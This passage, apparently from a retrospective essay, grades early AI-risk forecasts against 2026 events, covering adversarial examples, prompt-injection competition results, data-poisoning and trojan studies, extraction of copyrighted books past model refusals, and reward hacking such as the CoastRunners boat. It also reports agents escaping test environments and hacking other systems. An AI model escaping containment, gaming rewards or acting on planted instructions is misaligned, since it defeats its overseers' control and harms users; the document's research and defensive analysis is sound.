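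Three measures from 2026 provide a harder test. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that a US executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training its frontier models without live internet access, with a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Since August, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

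| Measure in 2026 | Nearest recommendation in 2016 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to models before release | Companies should keep the government informed of progress | Officials examining the model themselves |
| Containment during training and testing | Nobody should deploy a system without good evidence that it is safe | Precautions before deployment |
| Powers over general-purpose models | Existing regulators should adapt their rules for products such as cars and aircraft | A regulator for models with no single use |

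A defender of the council could reply that ordinary security concerns are enough to justify early access. A model that helps criminals break into computers is a familiar danger, and the council did want developers to test their systems extensively. The reply is also somewhat persuasive for the European powers, since a general-purpose model can spread bias or leak private data in many industries at once.

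The council's argument is much weaker for containment. When an ordinary program misbehaves in the laboratory, engineers switch it off and repair it. Cutting a model off from the internet during training makes sense mainly if the model might do damage through its own actions before its release. The right policy here therefore depends on whether the long-term worries have merit, so the argument fails. It was a reasonable guide to the 2017 budget, but officials also needed to know when to stop relying on it, and the council did not tie a change of policy to its milestones, though it could have.

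### What the professional societies told the White House

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published all the comments it received. Two came from leading professional bodies, and both played down superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), said that most experts thought it was "decades away and might never be realized". He also warned that exaggerated belief in AI leads people to use it carelessly, and that the resulting disappointment hurts research. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, the association whose Fellows Etzioni polled, said that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence and blamed a "false perception" created by successes such as AlphaGo.

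Others took the long-term risk seriously. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics:

- supervising systems when human feedback is scarce;
- making sure that people can interrupt a system;
- preventing reward hacking;
- learning what users want without asking them directly.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, asked for a standing body with an explicit long-term remit, arguing that short-term concerns would otherwise always push the subject aside. The council's monitoring subcommittee partly met this request but had no explicit long-term remit. The AI Safety Institute, which Britain created in 2023, was closer to Price's idea.

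The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. AAAI called research on making AI safer urgent, and the ACM group wanted better ways to verify systems and detect abnormal behaviour. They differed over what kind of engineering the problem needed. Smith wrote that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of other autonomous systems, so AI developers could borrow from established safety engineering. Andrew Critch of MIRI expected powerful systems to find "creative" or "clever" ways around the limits people set, so developers would have to think like computer-security specialists, who try to break into their own systems.

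Some software agents look for ways around their restrictions, which an autopilot does not do even when it fails. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Critch was therefore more accurate than AAAI about the mechanism of risk. But AAAI rightly warned that AI systems can act too fast and on too large a scale for people to monitor. It asked the government to consider limiting speed and scale in some settings, which is good advice for software agents too.

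The least accurate comment on this subject came from Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, who wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit" and that fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient. In the same set of comments, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that systems might pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differed from what people intended, which does not require sentience.

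Commenters who were worried about AI made odd predictions too. Manuel Beltran of Boeing feared that software copies of human brains would let the richest and most powerful people multiply their influence, but there was little sign of this by 2026. MIRI selected the excerpts that people usually quote from these comments, so the excerpts show the range of views better than how common each view was.

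### The JASON report of January 2017

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, mainly on defence. The Department of Defense asked it to explain recent advances in AI and say whether they were leading toward general AI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) dismisses existential risk and warns about deep learning, the method behind most of those advances. The dismissal made the news, under headlines such as Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. In its summary of the report, the Federation of American Scientists also drew attention to the warning.

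JASON wrote that claims of an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. This was a claim about opinion, and the survey by Grace and colleagues had already produced evidence against it, since most respondents took Russell's argument seriously. Russell had briefed JASON in July 2016.

JASON reasoned that the fears came from "one small area of research", general AI, which was making little progress, and that the methods advancing quickly might affect it "only modestly". But general-purpose systems grew out of those same methods, without needing a breakthrough in the small field that called itself AGI research.

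JASON had come close to foreseeing this. It included a photograph of a street musician with an accordion and noted that no machine could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the musician's bag, but added that deep learning might manage this with a large enough record of human activity. It also described how a network could learn language by predicting the next word of a sentence. Developers later used this method, with a different network design and vastly more text, to build chatbots that can discuss such a photograph.

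It is too early to tell whether JASON was right to dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe, because a decade without one is weak evidence about a rare event. JASON was wrong about how the risk could arise. It gave no date of its own but approvingly quoted a panel of AI researchers who expected no machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals" in the near future. It ranked general AI as a minor concern and advised the Defense Department to keep spending in that area "modest". That position was defensible in 2017 but is hard to defend now that leading developers expect general AI within a few years.

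JASON wrote that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and "attackability". It gave two reasons to expect the weakness to last. First, a trained network contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the network will respond to every input. Second, two networks trained differently for the same job will contain different numbers and will probably disagree about unusual cases.

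The space of possible inputs is also enormous. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, and the images that mean anything to people occupy tiny, intricately shaped regions of that space. A network will always misclassify some images, and an attacker can search for them. JASON gave the example of a panda photograph that a network labelled a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence, after a change people could not see.

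This half deserves high grades because the weaknesses were real and lasted. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still set out a research agenda for bringing machine learning and safety engineering together, and noted that public data sets existed for very few safety-critical uses. The mechanism JASON described also holds up, because developers still cannot predict a large model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters. Timing is harder to grade, since JASON described a present weakness without saying when it would cause harm.

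JASON was partly right about how highly to rank AI's poor reliability. It called this weakness a "potential roadblock" to military use, but the Defense Department's spending on AI continued to grow. The Congressional Research Service put the department's unclassified investment at just over $600 million in 2016 and $927 million in 2020. Civilians adopted chatbots in huge numbers without the guarantees JASON wanted. Users accepted the risk of poor reliability or did not notice it, and it limited use of the technology much less than JASON expected.

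JASON did not always follow its own warning. It wrote in its summary that policy now limited self-driving vehicles more than technology did, but later in the same document it wrote that, after millions of hours of work, their performance was "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments". The fatal Uber crash of 2018 supports the more cautious passage. JASON's briefings were unclassified and came largely from universities, so its judgments are weak evidence of what the armed forces were building.

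### Matheny and the "digital Flubber"

Jason Matheny directed IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. Eaves (2017) reported that the three technologies that concerned him most as potential threats were AI, biotechnology and cybertechnology. At a public event on 7 March 2018, Matheny said IARPA was "much less worried about 'Terminator' and Skynet scenarios" than about "digital 'Flubber'", a reference to the bouncing, chaotic substance in a 1997 comedy film. He meant badly engineered systems "vulnerable to either error or malicious attack from outside".

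Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn’t Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarised Matheny's remarks as a claim about which was the bigger "existential threat", but in the remarks it quoted, he compared worries and did not mention extinction. Three claims in his statement can be tested against later events.

| Claim | Occurrence | Mechanism | Timing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
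| Badly engineered AI systems will fail through error | Yes | Yes | No date given | Yes |
| Outsiders will attack AI systems successfully | Yes | Partly | No date given | Yes |
| Machines with a will of their own are a much smaller worry | Partly | Partly | No date given | Sound in 2018, doubtful by 2026 |

Within two weeks, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, which supported the claim about errors. Engineers had made a series of poor design decisions, and the car caused the death without having any intentions of its own.

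Matheny was also right to tell the audience that most common machine-learning systems were vulnerable to a few simple hacks, but the attacks took an unexpected form. The typical attack on a language model is now prompt injection, which needs only ordinary sentences and was not named until 2022. Defenses built for image classifiers in 2018 would have given a company little protection against it.

Matheny's advice has held up better than his examples. He wanted machine-learning researchers to adopt the habits of a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find flaws before an enemy does. This advice was useful because researchers could follow it without knowing which attacks would come. AI companies and government institutes now routinely test models this way before release.

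Matheny's claim about machines with a will of their own mentioned both "sentience" and "self-determination". He was right not to worry about sentience, since no known incident requires a sentient machine to explain it. Whether he was right about self-determination is less clear. JASON had distinguished two meanings of autonomy, freedom of will and the ability to follow complicated rules automatically, and had placed existing weapons entirely in the second category. A software agent in 2026 fits neither meaning well, because a person gives it a goal but it chooses its own intermediate steps, sometimes including steps that its instructions forbid.

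The contrast between bad engineering and disobedient machines therefore no longer held in 2026. When an agent escapes from a test environment, the engineers have left a gap in the barrier, and the agent has found and used it. Matheny's description covers the gap but leaves out the agent's part, which matters for the remedy because a more capable agent will find gaps that the last one missed. Better barriers help, but developers also have to train agents not to use the gaps they find. The Flubber image was more accurate than Matheny's explanation of it, since Nextgov described the substance as both autonomous and intelligent.

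### What ethics guidelines put first

Outside defence, officials and committees worried more about fairness and openness than about attacks. Santa Clara University's *On Artificial Intelligence and the Public Good*, written by an ethicist, called fears of superintelligence "highly speculative" and gave top priority to human oversight and transparency. Many organisations had similar priorities. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, about a fifth from government agencies and slightly more from companies, and counted the principles in each.

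| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Doing good | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy (of people) | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, and those that shared a principle often differed on what it required. "Avoiding harm" usually referred to discrimination, loss of privacy or physical injury. The counts measure what committees agreed to mention, not what they thought most dangerous. A committee can endorse transparency without harming anyone's interests, but a warning about a particular product may offend a member's employer.

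Principles of this kind are almost impossible to grade as forecasts, because they state what developers ought to do and seldom what will go wrong. They correctly implied that opaque and unfair systems would be a problem, but they gave engineers little help in understanding how these problems arise. Hardt's example of the false names is more useful than 68 endorsements of fairness, because it shows where to look for the error.

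British and European reports followed the same pattern, with some additions. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed five principles in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The first four covered the common good, fairness and intelligibility, privacy, and education. The fifth was a ban on giving AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. One of the seven requirements was technical robustness, including resistance to attackers who tamper with a system's training data. The group therefore shared JASON's concern, as well as the usual ones about fairness and privacy. Its members could not agree on whether general AI was a realistic prospect, but they recommended regular reassessment because the possible effects were so large. This gave European officials a reason to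 return to the question, whereas the White House had no such reason in 2016.

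## Laboratory attacks on machine learning models

JASON and the European Commission's expert group both warned that attackers could fool AI systems. The best evidence for such warnings came from laboratories, where researchers had been attacking models for several years and publishing their success rates. Others could repeat the experiments, so there was little doubt that the weakness was real. But such experiments cannot show whether anyone outside the laboratory will want to exploit the weakness, or how.

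Models still had this weakness in 2026, but the attack that mattered most was prompt injection, which threatens people who let AI agents read their email or write their code. Experts had more often pictured drivers and armies as the victims, and neither seems to have been harmed much by attacks on models so far.

### How small changes add up

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Suppose an attacker has a photograph *x* whose correct label is *y*. The attacker looks for the list of changes, δ, that makes the model's error as large as possible while keeping every change within a fixed limit, ε:

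δ* = arg max *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every number *i*

Here *L* measures the model's error, and "arg max" means the δ that makes that error largest. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original photograph and the altered one.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why small changes to an input can fool even very simple models. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A hypothetical classifier might look at four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and answer "tank" if the total is above zero and "school bus" if it is below. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.02 can lower the total by darkening every pixel that has a positive weight and brightening every pixel that has a negative one.

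| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.04 |

The original total is 1.00 − 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the classifier outputs "tank". The four changes lower the total by 0.12, to −0.02, and the output changes to "school bus". No single change would have been enough, since the largest lowers the total by only 0.04.

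In general, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, and *n* is the number of pixels. In the example, that is 0.02 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.12. With 10,000 pixels and similar weights, it would be 300, even though no pixel changes by more than before. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 3. An attack could therefore change how the model classifies a photograph with a total of 50, but camera noise would not, so ordinary testing can easily miss the problem.

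Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent, though people could still read the digits. The researchers argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly close to any given image. An attacker can therefore use the gradient, which measures how fast the error rises as each pixel changes, to decide which way to change every pixel. One deep network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. Training it on altered images cut that figure to 17.9 per cent, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was 81.4 per cent.

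The experiments have held up better than the theory that attacks work on deep networks because the networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this theory directly and found that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network. The network was also less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the theory implies. Researchers could produce the failure at will but did not agree on its cause, which made it hard to design a remedy.

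### Matheny's list of September 2019

Jason Matheny had by then left IARPA and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. On 4 September 2019 Matheny told an intelligence conference that many AI techniques "were built without intelligent adversaries in mind". According to C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, Matheny listed three main types of attack for developers to consider:

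- adversarial examples, which could make a classifier take a tank for a school bus or a porpoise;
- trojans, in which an attacker tampers with what a system learns from, so that it learns the wrong lesson;
- model inversion, in which an attacker works backwards from a trained model to the information used to train it.

Matheny added that less than 1 per cent of spending on AI research and development went to security, and that developers might later have to spend billions of dollars on repairs. The list is a good test case because it covers most of the attacks that laboratories had demonstrated by 2019. Matheny gave no dates and did not rank the three items. The mention of a tank, and a warning about models trained on classified data, suggest that Matheny was thinking of the US government as the victim.

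### Was the threat realistic?

Some of the sharpest criticism of this research came from people who had worked on it. Ian Goodfellow, the lead author of the 2014 paper, co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). He and his colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers on defences made much the same assumption, that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen image and may make only tiny changes to it. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face those limits and found no convincing example.

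The best-known example is a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer makes an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original.

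They also objected to how researchers measured the size of a change to an image. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it counts as a large change because it alters most of the pixel values. A defence could therefore pass the standard test and still fail against changes that nobody would notice.

Later evidence supports them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues in industry and academia, who could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients and summed up the position as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." In 2026 *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone evading an intrusion detector this way. Catalogues of "real-world" attacks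 also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. It noted that academics had carried out some of the attacks on working products without malice, which leaves open whether anyone else would want to.

Recorded hostile attacks of this kind on road signs or military classifiers are very hard to find. In March 2024 Matt Turek of DARPA, the US military's research agency, described GARD, a programme that built defences against them. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), he gave two "classical examples" of the danger, a tank misread as a school bus and a sticker on a stop sign. Matheny had used the same tank example almost five years earlier. Armed forces have good reason to keep such incidents secret, so the lack of public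 cases is weaker evidence that military systems haven't been attacked than that cars haven't.

Engineers had still not fixed the classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, called resistance to small image changes a "toy" problem and said it remained largely unsolved. Attackers had left the weakness alone because they had easier ways to get what they wanted. Laboratory results could not have shown this, because they measure how often an attack works, not what an attacker would gain from it.

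Gilmer and colleagues described an example that resembled the attacks that followed. An attacker plays a disguised command in a voicemail or television advertisement, and a home voice assistant responds by unlocking a security system or buying something. They doubted the example because it worked only with extra assumptions, such as the device not announcing what it was doing. Many software agents in 2026 do act without announcing each step.

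### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models made two new kinds of attack possible. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in the model's input, and the user is the victim.

Matheny's term "adversarial examples" covers these attacks only if the weakness is described broadly. JASON described it broadly, saying that nobody can check a model on every input and that attackers can search for its failures. That description fits an altered photograph and a planted instruction equally well.

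The image attack and prompt injection differ in their engineering details, however. The image attack combines many tiny changes, whereas prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form and may act on either. A limit on the size of changes is meaningless when the attacker can write anything. Rando and colleagues added that success is harder to define, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, and that human experts still find better attacks than automated search does. The typical attacker is therefore more like the spammers and pirates in the 2018 critique than the mathematicians of the 2014 paper.

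*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that produced the largest public measurement of prompt injection. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several leading developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 invented situations. For an attempt to count as successful, the agent had to do something harmful and, in nearly every case, also give the user no hint of it in its final reply. In one situation, an agent sorting a user's email marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

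Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts, and succeeded against every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

These rates and the 99 per cent of 2014 measure different things. The earlier researchers knew every weight in their classifier and could calculate the most damaging change, whereas the participants in the competition had to guess. A low success rate also protects a user less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

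The competition also made attacks easier than usual, because participants could read the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents were to a single planted message, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

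Developers still regard the problem as unsolved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. The harms tested included stolen private data, deleted files and unwanted payments. Reflection and other developers were also sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as customers use them.

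A few attacks have now been recorded outside such contests. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Those teams were looking for security flaws, but a month later Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

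The clearest case of deliberate prompt injection against real customers' agents came from a large Chinese technology supplier. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been prompting AI agents for local data and their operating instructions. The company described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and said in December that it would stop. Few people in 2019 would have named a large technology supplier as a likely attacker.

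### Trojans and poisoned training data

A model with a trojan behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a mark in an image, and then does what the attacker wants. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find it. IARPA, Matheny's former agency, announced a research programme on the problem in February 2019. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarised the programme's results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

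Their main finding about real attacks was that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". The programme's detectors had checked models shared online and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Attackers had used cruder methods, which left them little need for hidden triggers. Some uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code that runs when somebody opens the file. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

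The absence of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a good trojan goes unnoticed. Detection methods that worked on image models needed much more work before they were useful on language models. Four detectors scored perfectly on one set of language models, but when evaluators tried them on 12 other models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst result was close to random guessing. Removing a trojan without damaging the model remains unsolved.

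The programme also found that models can acquire something very like a trojan by accident. A classifier whose training images show cows mostly in fields may learn to rely on the grass to identify them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as they would a planted trojan. Detectors often raised false alarms over such models. The distinction between flawed and sabotaged models was less clear than Matheny's list had implied.

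Matheny's description of trojans, in which an attacker changes what the system learns from, applies well to language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make the attack less practical as models grew.

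Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, making the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in their input.

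The 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Reaching 0.1 per cent would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Diluting the poison in a larger training set therefore gave no protection.

The experiment has clear limits. The attack only made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past a developer's filters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar trojan. In a separate test, researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. A trigger could then make the model comply with such requests, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data.

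Of the items on the list, trojans have gained the most laboratory evidence, but there is still almost no evidence that they have caused actual harm. Matheny set no deadline, so his warning could still prove right. Reese and colleagues wrote that the threat had come to include "things we did not originally imagine", and gave the jailbreaking of language models as one example.

### Model inversion and memorised text

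In the third warning, Matheny said that anyone who trains a model on classified data should protect the model as carefully as the most secret document used to train it. Matheny reasoned that a model retains some of its training data and that an outsider may be able to recover it.

Extracting training data from a language model can be easier than the word "inversion" suggests, because an attacker does not always have to reconstruct a passage that the model has memorised and can print. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial systems (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel. Two of the systems at first refused to continue the text, and the last column shows how many attempts it took to get past the refusal.

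| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts to get past refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Harry Potter is an extreme case. The researchers tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of the text or less. They also chose the settings that worked best for each system, so the table doesn't reliably show which company's models leak most in general.

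Some larger claims are unreliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticised a study that reported recovering up to 85–90 per cent of some books. The study counted any match of five consecutive words, but a phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in almost anyone's writing. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words before concluding that a model has memorised a passage. Cooper, who also worked on the Harry Potter experiments, wrote the criticism after people planning copyright lawsuits asked about citing the study. Cooper still considers it well established that some language models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text.

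The consequences have so far been mainly legal. Ahmed and colleagues note that the first two American courts to rule on training with copyrighted books found that it can be lawful. Both courts remarked that the writers who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. A German court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, a music rights society, and held that both the text a model outputs and the copy stored inside it can infringe copyright. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

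Matheny was right that a trained model can reveal its training data, but the complaints have come from authors and songwriters, whose work was already public. No intelligence agency is known to have lost secrets this way. A famous novel also appears online many times, so a model probably memorises it far more readily than a memo that appears only once in its training data. The advice about classified models is still sound, because a single leak could do great harm and nobody can list everything a model has memorised.

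### Grades and the money question

| Warning | Occurrence | Mechanism | Timing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes, mainly through text | Partly | No date given | High, if prompt injection counts |
| Trojans | Only in experiments | Yes, in experiments | No date given | Still open |
| Model inversion | Yes | Partly | No date given | High for copyright, unknown for secrets |

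Laboratory researchers identified the right weaknesses for adversarial examples and model inversion, but they were wrong about what form the attacks would take and who the victims would be. For trojans, the form they expected has held up well, but victims have yet to appear.

Matheny's figure of less than 1 per cent is difficult to check, because C4ISRNET gave no source and the figure depends on what counts as security research. Academics were certainly studying the subject, since Gilmer and colleagues found dozens of papers on a single kind of defence. But papers cost little compared with building commercial AI systems, so the figure could easily be right.

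More money for defences would not necessarily have bought much safety. By 2018 researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors reported, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the later total above 50. In Route Fifty's *Machine learning*, Matheny proposed combining a neural network with a different type of model that would not share its weaknesses. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported in 2014 that one altered image often fools models of several types, and that averaging models together helped little.

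More funding in 2019 would probably have gone largely to protecting image classifiers, because most of the known attacks were on them. Some of that work carried over to language models. Developers now train these models on known attacks, much as Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on altered digits. Researchers also learned to distrust any defence that only its inventors had tested, which is a good reason to pay hundreds of outsiders to attack a model before criminals do.

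The most durable advice from the period may be to assume that the model will sometimes fail and to limit the harm when it does. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* makes this case in general, and the advice applies more strongly to agents than to the classifiers of 2019. For example, if an agent needs a person's approval to send money, a planted instruction cannot empty the account on its own, whatever form it takes.

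## Arguments and small experiments about badly specified goals

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues asked how an AI system could do harm when nobody wanted it to. The six researchers worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They cited few real accidents and reasoned mostly from how engineers train AI systems, with support from toy cases such as video games. They set superintelligence aside because they thought discussing it led to speculation, and described five problems that researchers could start testing immediately.

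The warning about reward hacking has aged very well. By 2026 testers had measured it in leading models from several developers, and it arose in the way the argument had described. The warning about human oversight also came true, most visibly in models that flattered their users. The other three warnings have a more mixed record. Neither the argument nor the toy cases could show how often any of these failures would happen or how much damage they would do.

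### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Much of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where this process goes wrong. The engineer may write the wrong objective, or know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while learning, or when it meets conditions its training did not cover. The researchers illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

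| Problem | Source of the trouble | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knock over a vase that stands in its way |
| Reward hacking | The robot can score well without doing the job | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a little of the work | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
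| Safe exploration | Learning means trying things out | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The world differs from the training | Wash an office pet with soap |

An engineer could deduct points for a broken vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. One general solution is to penalise all change:

score = *T* − *λ* × *d*(room now, room at the start)

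Here *T* is the number of points for the task, *d* measures how much the room has changed and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The robot also loses points when a colleague moves a chair, so it has a reason to stop the colleague. Engineers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, since letting go can cause harm.

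Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes. Engineers can't measure cleanliness directly, so they have to reward a cleaning robot for something it can detect, such as the absence of visible mess. A measure that normally tracks success may also stop doing so once a system optimizes hard for it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. For example, cleaning an office more thoroughly usually takes more bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. A machine also has to compute the reward, and a capable agent could tamper with that machine.

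"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described reward hacking as "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity", but gave no date. Its reasoning was that a complicated system offers more loopholes, just as a long program contains more bugs. It acknowledged that engineers could often correct the problem without much harm in the simpler systems of 2016.

The oversight problem arises when the ideal reward takes too long to measure for every training example. An ideal reward might be how happy a user would be after examining the work for several hours. Engineers instead use a quicker substitute, such as whether the user looks pleased on entering the room.

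Amodei and colleagues illustrated safe exploration, the problem of learning without taking dangerous actions, by asking whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. They noted that engineers already had ways to avoid dangerous actions. A robot helicopter could learn in a simulator, copy expert pilots or follow a fixed rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. But they doubted that fixed rules would be enough for an agent running a power grid, where too many things can go wrong.

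"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that a system facing distributional shift should usually perform well in the new conditions and should recognise when it is performing badly. Speech recognisers of the time often failed at both. Those trained on clean recordings made many mistakes with noisy ones and remained highly confident.

Other experts shared these concerns in 2016. Bostrom's institute recommended four research topics to the White House, including reward hacking and scalable oversight. X, Google's former laboratory for experimental projects, called all five problems "the right technical challenges" in its own comment, which MIRI excerpted.

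### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the best-known toy example of a badly specified goal. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

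The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its movement to hit each target as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, concluded from this that engineers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies". They suggested that an agent could imitate human players, learn from human feedback on its behaviour, or practise on many similar games until it picked up the common-sense idea that racers are meant to finish.

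Developers later built something like all three remedies into language models, which learn from human writing and then from human ratings, and can explain what a race is. The record of those models is therefore evidence about whether the remedies work, as well as whether the warning was right.

### Why the lesson applied to language models

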